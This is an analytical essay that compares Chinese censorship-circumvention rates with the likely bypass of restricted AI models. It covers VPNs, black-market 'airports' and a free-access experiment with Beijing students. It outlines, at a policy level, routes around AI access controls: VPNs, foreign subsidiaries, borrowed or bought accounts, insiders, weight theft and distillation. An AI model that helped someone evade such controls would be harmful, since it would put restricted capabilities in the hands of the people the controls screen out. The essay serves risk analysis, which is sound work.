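# Censorship circumvention rates as evidence on whether restricted AI models would leak or be bypassed

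## Blocked websites and restricted AI models: what is being compared

Many governments block access to certain websites within their countries. China's Great Firewall, the best-known system, blocks foreign sites and services at the country's network border. People can get past such a block with a circumvention tool, which is software or a service that lets a user reach a blocked site or service. The most common tools are proxies and virtual private networks (VPNs), both of which route the user's traffic through an intermediate server. *Evading the Locknet*, Batke and Edelson's study of Chinese censorship, gives the example of a reader in China who wants the *New York Times*. The reader's computer sends its request to a server that the censors have not identified, and that server fetches the page and passes it back. The censors' equipment detects only traffic to an unremarkable address. This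 works until the censors recognise the server and block it as well. A VPN hides the real destination or origin of a user's traffic in the same way.

Most people behind a block never use circumvention tools. In 2010 Harvard's Berkman Center estimated that no more than 3% of internet users in countries with substantial filtering did so, and thought the true figure was considerably lower. The political scientist Margaret Roberts (2017), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, explained the low figure by what she calls friction, meaning demands on time, money and effort that deter access without making it impossible. Most people don't make the effort because a similar domestic product is easy to reach. Those who do tend to be younger, richer, better educated and more interested in foreign affairs.

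AI developers and governments now restrict who can use some AI models. If modest obstacles keep about 97 in 100 internet users away from YouTube or foreign newspapers, they might also keep most people and organisations away from a restricted model. Few authors have made this argument at length. The evidence for and against it comes from particular cases of internet censorship and of AI services whose developers tried to shut certain users out.

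### How a developer or a state restricts a model

An AI model's weights are the learned numbers it uses to turn inputs into outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer. Most leading companies keep the weights private and run the model on their own servers. Customers use it through a chat application or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for download. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the range from models that no outsider can use to models released with their weights, code and training data.

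An access control is any measure by which a developer or a state limits who may use a model. The simplest is a regional block. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, does not sell there either. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that some users in China reach both services by VPN. The VPN hides the user's location from the company, whereas the newspaper reader's proxy hides the destination from the state. The *New York Times* is willing to serve readers in China, so they only have to get past the censor. Users of a blocked model have to get past the company that provides it, which can check more than a network address.

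AI companies have begun to check who their users are. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks for certain uses, in which an individual shows a physical government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and an organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number. A VPN does not get around these checks. To get past them, a person needs somebody else's documents, or somebody who will pass the check and then hand over the account.

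An organisation may not need to disguise itself to get around a restriction. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that firms from China and other barred places kept using its services, for example through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries. It responded by banning any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever that company operates, so an evader now has to hide its owner rather than its location.

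A seller's own government can also impose a regional block. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Secretary told Anthropic that two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, would fall under export controls covering foreign locations and foreign persons. Anthropic then cut off all customers, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The controls lasted about three weeks, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). During the same period, the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

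Release to approved users only is a tighter control. Under *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic gave a model called Claude Mythos Preview to eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in critical software. It has also restricted later models, such as *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which is available to vetted security teams and life scientists who apply through verification programmes. The general public gets Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. Anthropic says it worries that people could use the unrestricted abilities for cyberattacks or dangerous weapons. An outsider who wants Mythos 5.2 has to deceive the vetting staff, obtain an approved organisation's login, or get help from someone who works there.

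Someone who gets past any of these controls still depends on the developer's servers. The developer receives every request and can watch for abuse. Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default for this purpose. The developer can also close the account, but only after noticing that the wrong person is using it.

Secret weights are different because a thief who copies the file has the model for good. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Someone can also reproduce some of a restricted model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training a second model on its outputs, which is called distillation. This requires only large-scale access to the hosted model, so a weak regional block can undermine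 the secrecy of the weights.

### The share who get through, the number, and whether anyone does

A claim that a block "works" can mean that only a small share of people get through, that only a small number do, or that nobody does. The same block can succeed by one of these measures and fail by another.

One example is the Berkman Center's figure of about 3%, which Zuckerman (2010) explains in *How many people jump the Great Firewall?* He and his colleagues estimated that all the tools they studied had no more than 19 million users a month, and divided that by the 562 million internet users in countries that filter aggressively. The result is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and some of the 19 million were people in unfiltered countries who wanted to watch American television. Still, 3% of a very large population can be many millions of people.

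Suppose that 10,000 groups around the world want to use a restricted model for serious cyberattacks, and that the developer's controls stop 99.9% of them. These numbers are invented for illustration. A censor would consider a 0.1% circumvention rate a success, but here it would mean that ten groups have the model.

A censor cares mostly about what share of people get around its blocks. The Chinese government wants the great majority to read and talk on platforms it controls, and it can tolerate a minority who do not. Batke and Edelson think that Beijing concentrates on keeping easy, well-designed tools out of reach because inconvenience alone discourages many people, and that it may not consider the last few underground sellers worth removing. Margaret Roberts describes the state using threats and punishment against the high-profile people whose speech worries it most, such as journalists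 and activists, and relying on friction to deter everyone else.

A developer worried about catastrophic misuse, such as an attack with a biological weapon, cares whether anyone with both the intention and the skill to do great harm gets through. A student who borrows an account to finish an essay raises the share and number of people who bypass the restriction, but not the risk of catastrophe. A low bypass rate among the general public therefore reassures this developer only to the extent that it also holds for the few people the developer fears, who have very little in common with the average internet user.

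One successful theft or modification of a model's weights can also undo the rest of the control, because a thief can publish the file and a person who strips out the safeguards can pass on the altered copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says that a single modification of an open-weight model can give many users a version with compromised safeguards. It adds that the largest models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and adapt, so at the frontier the danger comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Censorship circumvention has a weaker version of the same effect, since one person with a VPN can tell the neighbours what the foreign papers say.

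The share of people who get around a restriction does matter for some AI harms. Fraud and spam grow with the number of people who commit them, and making access harder cuts that number. Bengio and colleagues similarly say that when hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face remove a harmful model that has already been published, this puts a significant barrier in front of many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can still find a copy elsewhere. A developer mainly concerned about petty misuse on a mass scale has good reason to find the censorship figures reassuring.

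### What an adoption rate of 3% can mean

The adoption rate is the share of all internet users in a place who use a circumvention tool. It mixes two things, how many people want what lies behind the block and how often those people succeed:

adoption rate = share who want access × bypass rate among those who want it

The bypass rate here is the share of people wanting a blocked website or restricted model who manage to reach it. Very different situations can produce the same 3% rate. The numbers in this table are illustrative and do not describe any country.

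| | Share who want access | Bypass rate among them | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, weak barrier | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| High demand, strong barrier | 60% | 5% | 3% |

The adoption rate alone cannot distinguish low demand from a strong barrier, and the two explanations support opposite forecasts. If the tools became free and effortless, adoption could rise from 3% to at most 5% under low demand, but to 60% under high demand. People who set out to obtain a particular AI model are roughly a group in which everybody wants access. If the 60% bypass rate from the low-demand case carried over to them, most would get the model, whereas nearly all would fail at the 5% rate from the strong-barrier case. The inference from censorship to AI therefore depends on the strong-barrier explanation. If low demand were the true explanation, the 3% would mainly reflect how few people want foreign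 news and would be very weak evidence of how well barriers hold.

There is some evidence on people who do want access. *International Bloggers and Internet Control* (Hal Roberts, Zuckerman and colleagues, 2011) surveyed bloggers featured on Global Voices, an international citizen media site, in December 2010 and received replies from 244 of the 1,080 approached. Among those living in heavily filtering countries, 78.7% used a circumvention tool at least occasionally, compared with the same research group's earlier estimate of at most 3% for the public. The 78.7% figure is rough because the published percentages imply that this subgroup had only about 60 members.

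Among bloggers who had never used a circumvention tool, excluding those who lived without filtering, 45% said they had no need for blocked content, and about three in ten said they lacked the knowledge or the tools. If the 45% figure also holds in the heavily filtering countries, the bypass rate among bloggers there who wanted access was higher than 78.7%, perhaps near 87%. That is much closer to the weak barrier than to the strong one. But the bloggers differed from the public in ability as well as desire, and 77% of all respondents had a university degree, so their bypass rate doesn't show how often less skilled people who wanted access would have succeeded.

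The formula is also a simplification. Some people use the tools for reasons unrelated to blocked sites. Of the bloggers who used them, 46% did so mainly for privacy, though in China 90% did so mainly for access. People want blocked sites to different degrees. A person may want a foreign site enough to click on a link but not enough to pay for a VPN. Someone who has never heard of the site counts as not wanting it, but may want it after hearing about it.

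The share of people who want access to a restricted AI model depends heavily on the available substitutes. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. A person in a blocked region who wants help with an email has little reason to bother with a VPN when a good local model will do. A group that needs the newest model's skill at finding software flaws has no such substitute, so it will keep seeking access even when restrictions lead other users to switch.

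## How many people in China get past the Great Firewall

Published estimates of the share of China's internet users who get past the Great Firewall range from about 3% to about 30%. The Chinese government probably has a good figure, since it puts great effort into detecting unapproved VPN traffic, but it doesn't publish one. Outside estimates draw on surveys, user numbers for individual tools and, most recently, leaked files from a surveillance company. Much of the tenfold gap arises because these estimates cover different groups of people and different activities.

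### Where the 3% and the 30% come from

The Berkman Center's 2010 figure of 3% covers all heavily filtering countries, not China alone, but later writers have applied it to China. Roberts told a US congressional commission in 2017 that surveys found around 3–5% of urban residents in China using a VPN, but her footnote cites a survey in her own book for the 5% and the Berkman report for the 3%.

Of the 19 million monthly users in the Berkman figure, 15 million used simple web proxies, which are websites that fetch a blocked page for the visitor. Zuckerman explained that the operators made their money from English-language advertisements. They therefore preferred an American student trying to open Facebook at school to a user in Iran, and many turned away visitors from less profitable countries.

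The 2015 estimate of about 30% comes from a commercial survey by GlobalWebIndex, a market research firm now called GWI. The World Economic Forum's *How well does China embrace the internet?* (2015) reports the result as 148 million people in China, or 32% of internet users there, who had used a VPN. GWI describes this as one in three online adults, compared with a quarter of online adults aged 16 to 64 worldwide. The most common motive in China was better entertainment, including services such as Netflix that did not operate there. A person who used a VPN to watch Netflix was getting around a company's regional block, much like a user in China who opens ChatGPT today.

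Batke and Edelson cite another estimate of about 30% for 2018. At the end of that year, GlobalWebIndex surveyed 138,962 internet users aged 16 to 64 in 40 countries. Its report, *VPN Users Around the World*, gives 30% as the worldwide share who had used a VPN or proxy in the past month. China was not in the top ten, where the lowest figure was Singapore's 33%. If the Chinese figure was near 30%, people behind the Great Firewall were about as likely to use VPNs as people elsewhere, most of whom faced no comparable block. Such surveys evidently pick up a lot of ordinary VPN use, such as hiding one's browsing or opening files at work. In *Bridging Barriers*, an interview study of people who make and use circumvention tools, Xue, Ablove and colleagues (2024) point out that a company's internal VPN isn't a circumvention tool.

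The estimate of about 3% for 2022 is harder to judge because Batke and Edelson don't give a method for it. VOA's *China’s VPN Usage Nearly Doubles Amid Internet Censorship* bases its claim that use nearly doubled in 2023 on data from Techopedia, a technology education site, and doesn't explain how the data were collected. Even if both claims are right, the share stayed well below 10%.

App-store download counts are also a poor measure of VPN use in China. Cybernews ranked 106 countries by downloads of the 50 most popular VPN apps from Apple's and Google's stores, and China came last. But Google's store doesn't operate in mainland China, and the authorities keep unapproved VPNs out of Apple's Chinese store. The ranking therefore misses people who download tools directly from a provider's website or use a foreign store account, according to TechRadar's *China ranks last in VPN adoption globally*.

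Figures for a single tool over time avoid some of these problems. Lantern, an international circumvention service, had more than 4 million monthly users in China at the start of 2023 and fewer than half a million at the start of 2025. Even the higher number is only about 0.4% of China's more than one billion internet users. Total circumvention may have fallen much less than Lantern's nearly 90%, because users can switch services. Of the 24 users in Russia and China whom Xue and colleagues interviewed, eleven described moving continually from one service to the next as censors blocked them, and one kept a stock of backups.

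### Leaked traffic data from Xinjiang

Geedge Networks is a Chinese company that sells internet surveillance and censorship technology. In 2022 and 2023 it ran a field test in Xinjiang, the heavily policed Uyghur region in the north-west, where it monitored traffic on the networks of the three largest carriers. An anonymous source later gave more than 100,000 of the company's documents to a group of media and research organisations. *Behind the Great Firewall* (Batke and Edelson, 2026) uses the leaked weekly traffic reports to estimate how many people in the region used VPNs. The leak included reports on China Unicom and China Mobile for January to July 2023, but none on China Telecom.

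Traffic to and from foreign countries averaged just over 4% of all the traffic that crossed the region's border, and it never reached 6%. Geedge also tracked a list of foreign services by name, including Google, WhatsApp and Twitter, most of which China blocks. Together these usually made up less than 1% of foreign traffic, which is less than 0.04% of the total. (Batke and Edelson print 0.004%, apparently a slip.)

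Batke and Edelson estimated an upper bound of 4% of traffic by assuming that all foreign traffic travelled by VPN to banned sites. The true share is lower, since China did not ban every foreign service.

For a lower bound they counted internet addresses. On an average day about 154,000 addresses connected to the listed services, but a person who opened both Google and WhatsApp would appear twice in that sum. They therefore took only the service with the most addresses, Google, with about 48,000. They then assumed that the two carriers handled roughly half of the region's traffic, so they doubled the number and rounded up:

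48,000 × 2 ≈ 100,000 people a day

100,000 ÷ 25 million residents = 0.4%

The share of VPN users in Xinjiang was estimated to be in the low single digits, with a floor of 0.4% and a ceiling of 4%.

Both bounds are less certain than they appear. The upper bound is based on share of traffic, which probably understates the share of people because VPN users still do most things on domestic apps. If VPN users consumed an average amount of data and sent a quarter of it abroad, 4% of traffic would correspond to 16% of people. The data make it unlikely that a third of the population regularly streams foreign video, but they are consistent with a sizeable group of occasional users.

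The floor of 100,000 has errors in both directions. It is a daily count, so it misses most people who use a VPN only once a week or once a month. But each address exchanged only 1.7 megabytes a day with Google on average, less than a search requires, and Batke and Edelson strongly suspect that most attempts to connect failed. They also think that the people who got through were mostly using state-approved VPNs, which businesses rely on and the authorities can monitor. A black-market VPN would have hidden the destination from Geedge. The 100,000 are therefore probably mostly people who failed to connect or had permission, and the people who successfully evaded the firewall are probably in the remaining foreign traffic.

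Batke and Edelson stress that Xinjiang is unlike the rest of China. The state has severely punished people there for having WhatsApp on their phones, so fear probably reduces circumvention. They expect higher rates in provinces such as Zhejiang and Guangdong, where software engineers use VPNs to share code. But the technical censorship was largely the same across the country, and they reason that even double or triple Xinjiang's rate would be a single-digit percentage.

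The reports also show that WhatsApp traffic on China Unicom jumped for about three weeks in late May and early June 2023, and the app's user base grew by several orders of magnitude. Batke and Edelson don't know why. They guess that a new circumvention tool worked for a short time, or that a technical change let the traffic through. Either way, use rose when access became easier, so some of the low use must be due to the barrier rather than indifference, though how much is unclear. At its peak, WhatsApp accounted for about 0.1% of all traffic, and across the reports the five leading domestic apps had 25 times as many users as the five leading foreign ones.

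### The 2015 survey of urban residents

Roberts's *Censored* (2018) analyses a 2015 survey in which 60% of urban respondents had ever used the internet. Of those internet users, 52% knew that the Great Firewall existed and could be bypassed. Only 5% of all respondents had ever crossed the Firewall.

These percentages have different denominators, so they need converting before anyone can compare them:

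share of all respondents who knew = 60% × 52% ≈ 31%

share of those who knew who had ever crossed = 5% ÷ 31% ≈ 16%

Of every 100 urban residents, 40 had never been online, 29 had been online but did not know about the Firewall and the ways around it, 26 knew but had never crossed it, and 5 had crossed it at least once. About one in six of those who knew had crossed it. Most other estimates are given as a share of internet users, and by that measure about 8% had crossed it.

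When the researchers asked people who knew about circumvention why they had not tried it, many said they had no reason to, did not know how, or found it too much bother. Very few mentioned fear, though someone afraid to get past the Firewall may also be afraid to say so in a survey. People who had got past the Firewall were more likely to know English, to have travelled abroad or to work for a foreign company.

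The one-in-six figure still understates the bypass rate among people who want access, because some of the 26 who didn't cross had no reason to. If that was true of half of them, then 5 of the remaining 18 succeeded, or about 28%. Half is an illustrative assumption, since Roberts testified only that "many" people gave each reason. But excluding any number of them raises the rate, so neither the 5% nor the 16% describes the chances of somebody who sets out to get a particular restricted AI model.

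The survey is also a reason to doubt the apparent fall in circumvention from 30% to 3%. Batke and Edelson attribute the fall mainly to a crackdown on VPNs that began in 2017, and partly to the success of domestic apps. But in the 2015 survey, two years before the crackdown, only about 8% of urban internet users had ever crossed the Firewall, while the GlobalWebIndex figure for the same year was 32%. Most of the difference between the old high figures and the new low ones probably comes from differences in survey method.

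| Estimate | Population | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkman Center, 2010 | Internet users in all heavily filtering countries | Use of a circumvention tool in a month | At most 3% |
| GWI, 2015 | Internet users in China | Ever used a VPN | 32% |
| *Censored*, 2015 survey | Urban residents of China, online or not | Ever crossed the Firewall | 5% (about 8% of internet users) |
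| Estimate cited by Batke and Edelson, 2022 | Internet users in China | Not stated | About 3% |
| Batke and Edelson, 2023 data | Residents of Xinjiang | Use of any VPN, approved or not | Above 0.4%, in the low single digits |

The better evidence suggests that a single-digit percentage of China's whole population regularly gets past the Great Firewall. Nobody has measured the rate well enough to choose between 2% and 8%.

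### Why most people don't cross

Roberts describes censorship in China as a tax on information. People can't read everything, so they spend time only on what seems worth it. To reach a blocked foreign site, they have to find a VPN, pay for it and perhaps read instructions in a foreign language. Because the internet offers so much else for free, even a little extra effort or expense sends most people elsewhere, which economists would describe as elastic demand for any one source of information.

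Small obstacles seem to have large effects. Fewer censors work at weekends, so posts written on a Friday stay up longer, and *Censored* reports that discussion of sensitive events lasts longer when they happen on a weekend. The book also reports that in 2014 about 1.7% of internet users in Hong Kong, where Twitter was not blocked, posted on it each day, compared with 0.2% in mainland China, where it was. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the block, because mainland users also had Sina Weibo, a similar service in Chinese. Zuckerman noticed the same pattern in 2010, when Twitter had an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 users in China and Sina claimed 20 million for its own service.

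Friction is one of three methods of censorship in Roberts's account, alongside fear and flooding. Fear, the threat of punishment, has a drawback for the censor because people must know the rules to be afraid of breaking them. In one study, she compared pairs of similar social media users who had written similar posts, only one of which the censors had removed. The users whose posts were removed were more likely to keep writing about the topic. In another study, people who saw a page announcing a block tried harder to read about the subject and afterwards were less supportive of internet regulation. A slow or missing page provokes less anger because many users take it for a technical fault.

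Flooding means filling the internet with distractions. Roberts and her co-authors estimated that government workers write about 448 million social media posts a year under assumed names, mostly cheerful and concentrated around moments of crisis. These posts make alternatives to sensitive news more plentiful and easier to find, without drawing attention to what the state wants to hide.

In later work she argues that people can withstand censorship only if they are aware of it, have an incentive to look for the missing information, and have the resources to get round the block. The 2015 survey found people who lacked each of these. Nearly half of the internet users were unaware of the censorship, some said they had no reason to get round it, and others lacked the resources because they did not know how.

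Domestic apps make people in China less aware of the firewall and give them less reason to bypass it. One provider told Xue and colleagues that people in China "almost never accidentally stumble upon" a censored website, because Chinese services cover nearly everything they do online. Another survey from 2015, cited by Batke and Edelson, found that about a fifth of Chinese internet users did not know that sites such as Google were inaccessible. Even people who dislike censorship may stay with the local product because everyone they know uses it. One person Xue and colleagues interviewed tried to move a family chat to Signal, an encrypted messaging app, but three people could not easily leave WeChat, where they had the rest of their social life.

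Some needs have no good domestic substitute. Xue and colleagues heard from people who wanted GitHub for programming, Wikipedia for study or foreign universities' application pages. Most of the users they interviewed gave practical needs or entertainment as their main reason for using a tool, and a smaller group gave political reasons. The incentive to get past the firewall can also rise suddenly. Many more people in China obtained VPNs in the days after the 2015 chemical explosions in Tianjin, when they urgently wanted news, and after the state suddenly blocked Instagram in 2014. Margaret Roberts calls this the "Achilles heel" of friction in Stanford REAP's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*.

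Fear, rather than friction, may keep a larger share of people behind the firewall now than it did in 2015. In April 2026 LetsVPN, a well-known circumvention tool, announced that it would leave mainland China, according to Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report*. In a notice the same month, Shaanxi Telecom and a hosting provider ordered a ban on all overseas traffic and threatened to immediately cut off anyone running a VPN or proxy, Chinascope reported. Since September, universities, hospitals and government offices in several parts of the country have warned people that circumvention is illegal, encouraged them to report it and bought equipment that monitors users by their real names, according to China Digital Times' *【立此存照】“使用即违法”* (2026). All the estimates above predate these measures, so the share of people who cross may now be lower.

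### Airports

People in China no longer need technical skill to get past the Firewall. They can buy access from black-market services that users call "airports", because they take people to a foreign internet. Batke and Edelson found advertised prices of 15 to 188 renminbi a month, or about $2 to $26. Some customers order a box online that connects to their Wi-Fi and brings foreign streaming services to their television. Patrick Boehler, a media researcher whom Batke and Edelson interviewed, suggests that these buyers may not know they are using an airport. The trade goes back to at least 2010, when a reader in China commented under Zuckerman's article that sellers on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, offered three months of access for as little as $2.

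Finding a seller is harder than using the service. Censors block the tools' websites and delete posts about them, so 19 of the people Xue and colleagues interviewed relied on word of mouth. Another common method was to use a poor tool, such as an untrustworthy free VPN, to search Google for a better one. One person paid an anonymous contact on WeChat, received software and a login, and never learned whether the service had a name. Some established providers also sell access in bulk to resellers, who sell it to individuals.

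The airports let people without technical skill get through. Only the operator needs that skill, and one operator can serve thousands or tens of thousands of customers, according to local governments that have prosecuted sellers. A customer needs a contact, a few dollars and a reason to cross. People who cross tend to be richer and better educated, but that probably has more to do with their interests and acquaintances than with technical ability. If the same kind of market grew up around a restricted AI model, the difficulty of the bypass would protect the model only until someone competent began selling the bypass.

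Censors can still keep such a market small. Popular services attract their attention, so sellers have to stay obscure, which keeps casual customers away. One provider with users in China told Xue and colleagues that the censors could probably shut everyone down but chose to "leave a crack".

It is still unclear why so few people pay $2 a month for a tool that requires no expertise. Some have never heard of the airports, and others reasonably distrust them because some sellers are scammers. Many may not want to see what the firewall blocks. Telling these explanations apart would require removing the price and the search for a seller, then tracking who used the tool. An experiment that gave university students in Beijing free access did roughly that.

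## The experiment that gave Beijing students a free bypass tool

Between 2015 and 2017 the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave nearly a thousand university students in Beijing a free tool for getting past the Great Firewall and logged how they used it. They reported in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) that free access alone did not lead students to look for politically sensitive information, but a few months of encouragement did, and the effect lasted. The figures for individual groups come from a September 2018 draft of the paper (Chen and Yang, 2018).

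### How the experiment worked

In November 2015 Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 undergraduates, 1,490 from one of China's top universities and 317 from a slightly lower-ranked one. They described the study as research on students' beliefs and attitudes in an age of globalisation, and did not mention circumvention tools because that might have attracted students who already wanted one. Of the recruits, 331 were already using a tool, including 22% of those at the elite university and 3.4% at the other. Chen and Yang continued to survey these existing users for comparison but left them out of the experiment.

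They divided the other 1,476 students at random into four groups:

- 313 received free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months.
- 650 received the same access, plus encouragement to read foreign news during the first four months.
- 185 received nothing and stayed behind the firewall as before.
- 328 received the encouragement without the access. They could not open the sites it described, so they showed whether the messages alone changed anyone's attitudes.

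The tool was one of the best on the market and normally cost $25 a month. It took less than a minute to set up and then ran by itself on phones and computers. Students received it as a lottery prize by email and WeChat. Another 100 students won a year's subscription to Youku, a Chinese video service, which let the researchers check whether students were ignoring prizes that arrived this way.

The encouragement began with two months of newsletters about blocked foreign sites, such as the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*, and how their reporting differed from domestic news. Four quizzes followed over the next two months, each paying $2.50 for a correct answer, which students could find within a couple of minutes on the front page of the *Times*' Chinese edition. One quiz asked what percentage of China's underground water was polluted. The encouragement ended in March 2016, and the free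 access continued for another year.

The tool's server logged students' visits to sites hosted abroad under participant numbers instead of names, producing about 1.5 billion entries. It could not record what students read on encrypted services such as Facebook and Twitter, so the logs may omit some political material they saw there.

### What the students did with it

Nearly half of the students who received only access never activated the tool. But 86% of the Youku winners activated their prize within a week, so most students evidently read the messages. The table compares the two groups that had access. An active user is someone who used the tool on more than 40 days after the encouragement ended.

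| | Access only | Access and encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Activated the tool | 54.6% | 68.2% |
| Active users | 39.6% | 45.5% |
| Active users' time on all foreign sites | 79 minutes a day | 70 minutes a day |
| Active users' time on the *New York Times* | 0.18 minutes a day | 1.13 minutes a day |

Active users in the access-only group spent well over an hour a day on foreign sites, mostly on Google, YouTube, social media and entertainment. They spent about 11 seconds a day on the *New York Times*. Fewer than 5% of them visited foreign news sites more than twice a week, and that share did not grow over the months.

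The newsletters did not change this. Students began to read the *Times* only when the quizzes paid them to, and those who had activated the tool then spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the site. After the payments stopped, active users in the encouraged group still read it for 6.7 minutes a week more than active users with access alone. Their reading time rose to more than two and a half times its usual level during the week of the Panama Papers, a leak about the offshore wealth of politicians and their relatives. According to the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), encouraged students spent about nine minutes on the site around the 50th anniversary of the Cultural Revolution, compared with about two for the access-only group.

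When the free subscription ran out in April 2017, Chen and Yang offered the students the same tool for $4.50 a month. About 23% of the encouraged group paid for it, and another 29% said they would buy a different tool, so 52% were likely to keep their access. In the access-only group, nearly 21% intended to continue. Fewer than 1% of the students who had never had access bought the tool at that price.

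Reading foreign news also changed what students thought. By the end of the experiment, students encouraged to read it were more pessimistic about China's economy, trusted its government 21.3% less than unexposed students did, and were 64% more likely to plan on graduate study abroad, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, the Stanford research centre SCCEI's summary of the published paper.

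Their roommates learned a little too. When a student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was on average 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. Chen and Yang suggest several reasons why the effect was small. People who have not heard of an event cannot ask about it, so the informed student has to raise the subject, which may feel risky. Informed students also tended to assume that everyone else already knew. Existing users also tended to live together, as about three-quarters of them had a roommate who used a tool, compared with about a quarter of the other students.

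### Low demand or high cost

Adoption figures alone cannot show whether low use comes from low demand or a strong barrier, but the experiment comes close to separating the two. It removed most of the obstacles: the price, the search for a seller and nearly all the effort. If these had been the only things keeping the students from foreign news, the access-only group would have read some. They read almost none, so for news the main explanation must be low demand.

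Chen and Yang also tried to find out why demand was low. Fewer than 1% of the students were unaware of censorship, so ignorance of it was not the reason. Fear does not seem to have been the main reason either, because $2.50 was enough to get students reading. The students knew that the service would log their activity. Most of them used the tool at some point for pornography, which suggests that active users did not mind the logging, but some of those who never activated it may have stayed away for that reason. Youku posed no such risk, so its 86% activation rate does not rule this out.

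Chen and Yang's preferred explanation is that students underestimated how much foreign news would add to what they already read. They formalise this as a one-armed bandit problem, in which a person chooses repeatedly between a familiar option and an unfamiliar one whose value she can learn only by trying it. If her first guess about the unfamiliar option is too low, she never tries it and never learns that she was wrong. A temporary payment gets her to try it, and she continues after the payment ends if the option is better than she expected. The survey answers fit this account, since encouraged students came to rate foreign outlets more highly. A habit formed during the quizzes could also explain the answers, at least in part, and Chen and Yang say that their design cannot fully separate the two explanations.

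Demand for the open internet as a whole was much higher than demand for news. The original sample of 1,807 allows a rough estimate of how much of it the ordinary barrier was holding back. Suppose that all 1,476 students without a tool would have responded to free access as the access-only group did:

share who use a tool when it is free = (331 + 39.6% × 1,476) ÷ 1,807 ≈ 51%

share who already had one = 331 ÷ 1,807 ≈ 18%

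bypass rate among those who want access ≈ 18% ÷ 51% ≈ 36%

By this estimate, about half of the students wanted an uncensored internet enough to use it when it was free, and about a third of those had obtained it on their own. The estimate includes students who would use a tool only if somebody gave it to them, so the bypass rate was presumably higher among those with a stronger desire. Free access would have nearly tripled the number of users, so friction mattered a good deal for access, even though it explains little about news reading. Similarly, about 40% of the access-only group used the tool regularly while it was free, but only about 21% intended to continue once they had to pay.

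### A firewall that survives wide access

Chen and Yang then simulated what share of students could answer a question about the Panama Papers if many more of them got past the censorship. In the simulation, a student can learn the answer directly from foreign news or from a roommate who has read about it, and the rates for both come from the experiment.

Free access for every student would raise the share who knew the answer about the Panama Papers by only 3 percentage points, because few would use it to read news. If every student also received the encouragement, the share would rise by another 30 points, to 98%. It would stay above 90% even if students then had to pay for access, assuming 72% of the newly exposed did so. That assumption looks high compared with the 52% who bought a tool or said they would at the end of the experiment. Of the eleven events in the quizzes, students also learned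 about the Panama Papers most readily, so knowledge of a less famous story would probably spread less.

The published paper concludes that Chinese censorship could survive a large increase in access as long as demand stays low. The draft adds that censorship would be fragile if something raised demand. This may be why the state can leave holes in the firewall for businesses and determined individuals but still needs the firewall. Without it, foreign newspapers could advertise to Chinese readers and raise demand on a large scale, as the quizzes did among a few hundred students.

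The simulation assumes that the government and the press would not change their behaviour. In reality, the authorities would probably respond to millions of new readers of foreign news with a crackdown, though reading it might also become more acceptable and less frightening. The participants were also elite students. Chen and Yang note that the effects could be larger for them than for the general population because they are curious and good with technology, or smaller because they are better informed to begin with and have more to gain from the existing system.

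### Which findings carry over to AI

Chen and Yang's main result concerns students who did not know whether they would value what lay behind the block. It excludes the 331 students who had already decided that they did. A research group that tries to get hold of Mythos 5.2 is much more like those 331 students than like the 1,476 others, because the group already wants the model. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect such a group to lose interest. It also does not show how often determined people fail, because a student could get past the barrier it studied for a few dollars a month.

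The result is more relevant to casual users who settle for a domestic model because they assume it is just as good. But they can test that assumption more easily than the students could, since anyone who has used one chatbot has some idea of what a better one would do. Experience may matter more than publicity here, as it did in the experiment, where newsletters describing foreign news had no visible effect but reading the news did. Customers of Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, know first-hand what the model can do and where its safeguards stop it, so some of them will know exactly what they would gain from Mythos.

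The experiment also shows that few students who gained access used it in the way that worries the authorities. Of every 100 students in the access-only group, about 40 became active users and at most 2 regularly read foreign news, which the state built the firewall partly to prevent. Similarly, most people who get past an AI company's controls probably want help with code, homework or translation. The harmful share may well be smaller than 2%, because a serious attack takes far more skill, money and intent than reading a newspaper.

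The 2% figure comes from students who received the tool without asking for it, though, and they differ from people who make an effort to get past a barrier. Before the experiment, existing users were willing to pay 70% more for access than other students were and thought more highly of foreign news. At the end, they scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher than the control group on an index of political and historical knowledge. Access with encouragement raised that index by about 0.4 standard deviations, roughly half the gap, and much of the rest may reflect existing differences between students who look for a tool and those who don't.

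A barrier can therefore raise the proportion of dangerous people among those who get through, even as it lowers their number. Suppose that a million people would like to try a restricted model and that 100 of them intend serious harm. The controls stop 95% of the curious but only half of the 100, who try harder. About 50,000 people get through, and 50 of them are dangerous, or 0.1%, which is ten times the share in the original million. These numbers are invented, but the same effect occurs whenever people with a harmful purpose try harder than everyone else. The controls would still halve the number of dangerous users, which is a benefit, but a much smaller one than the 95% success rate suggests.

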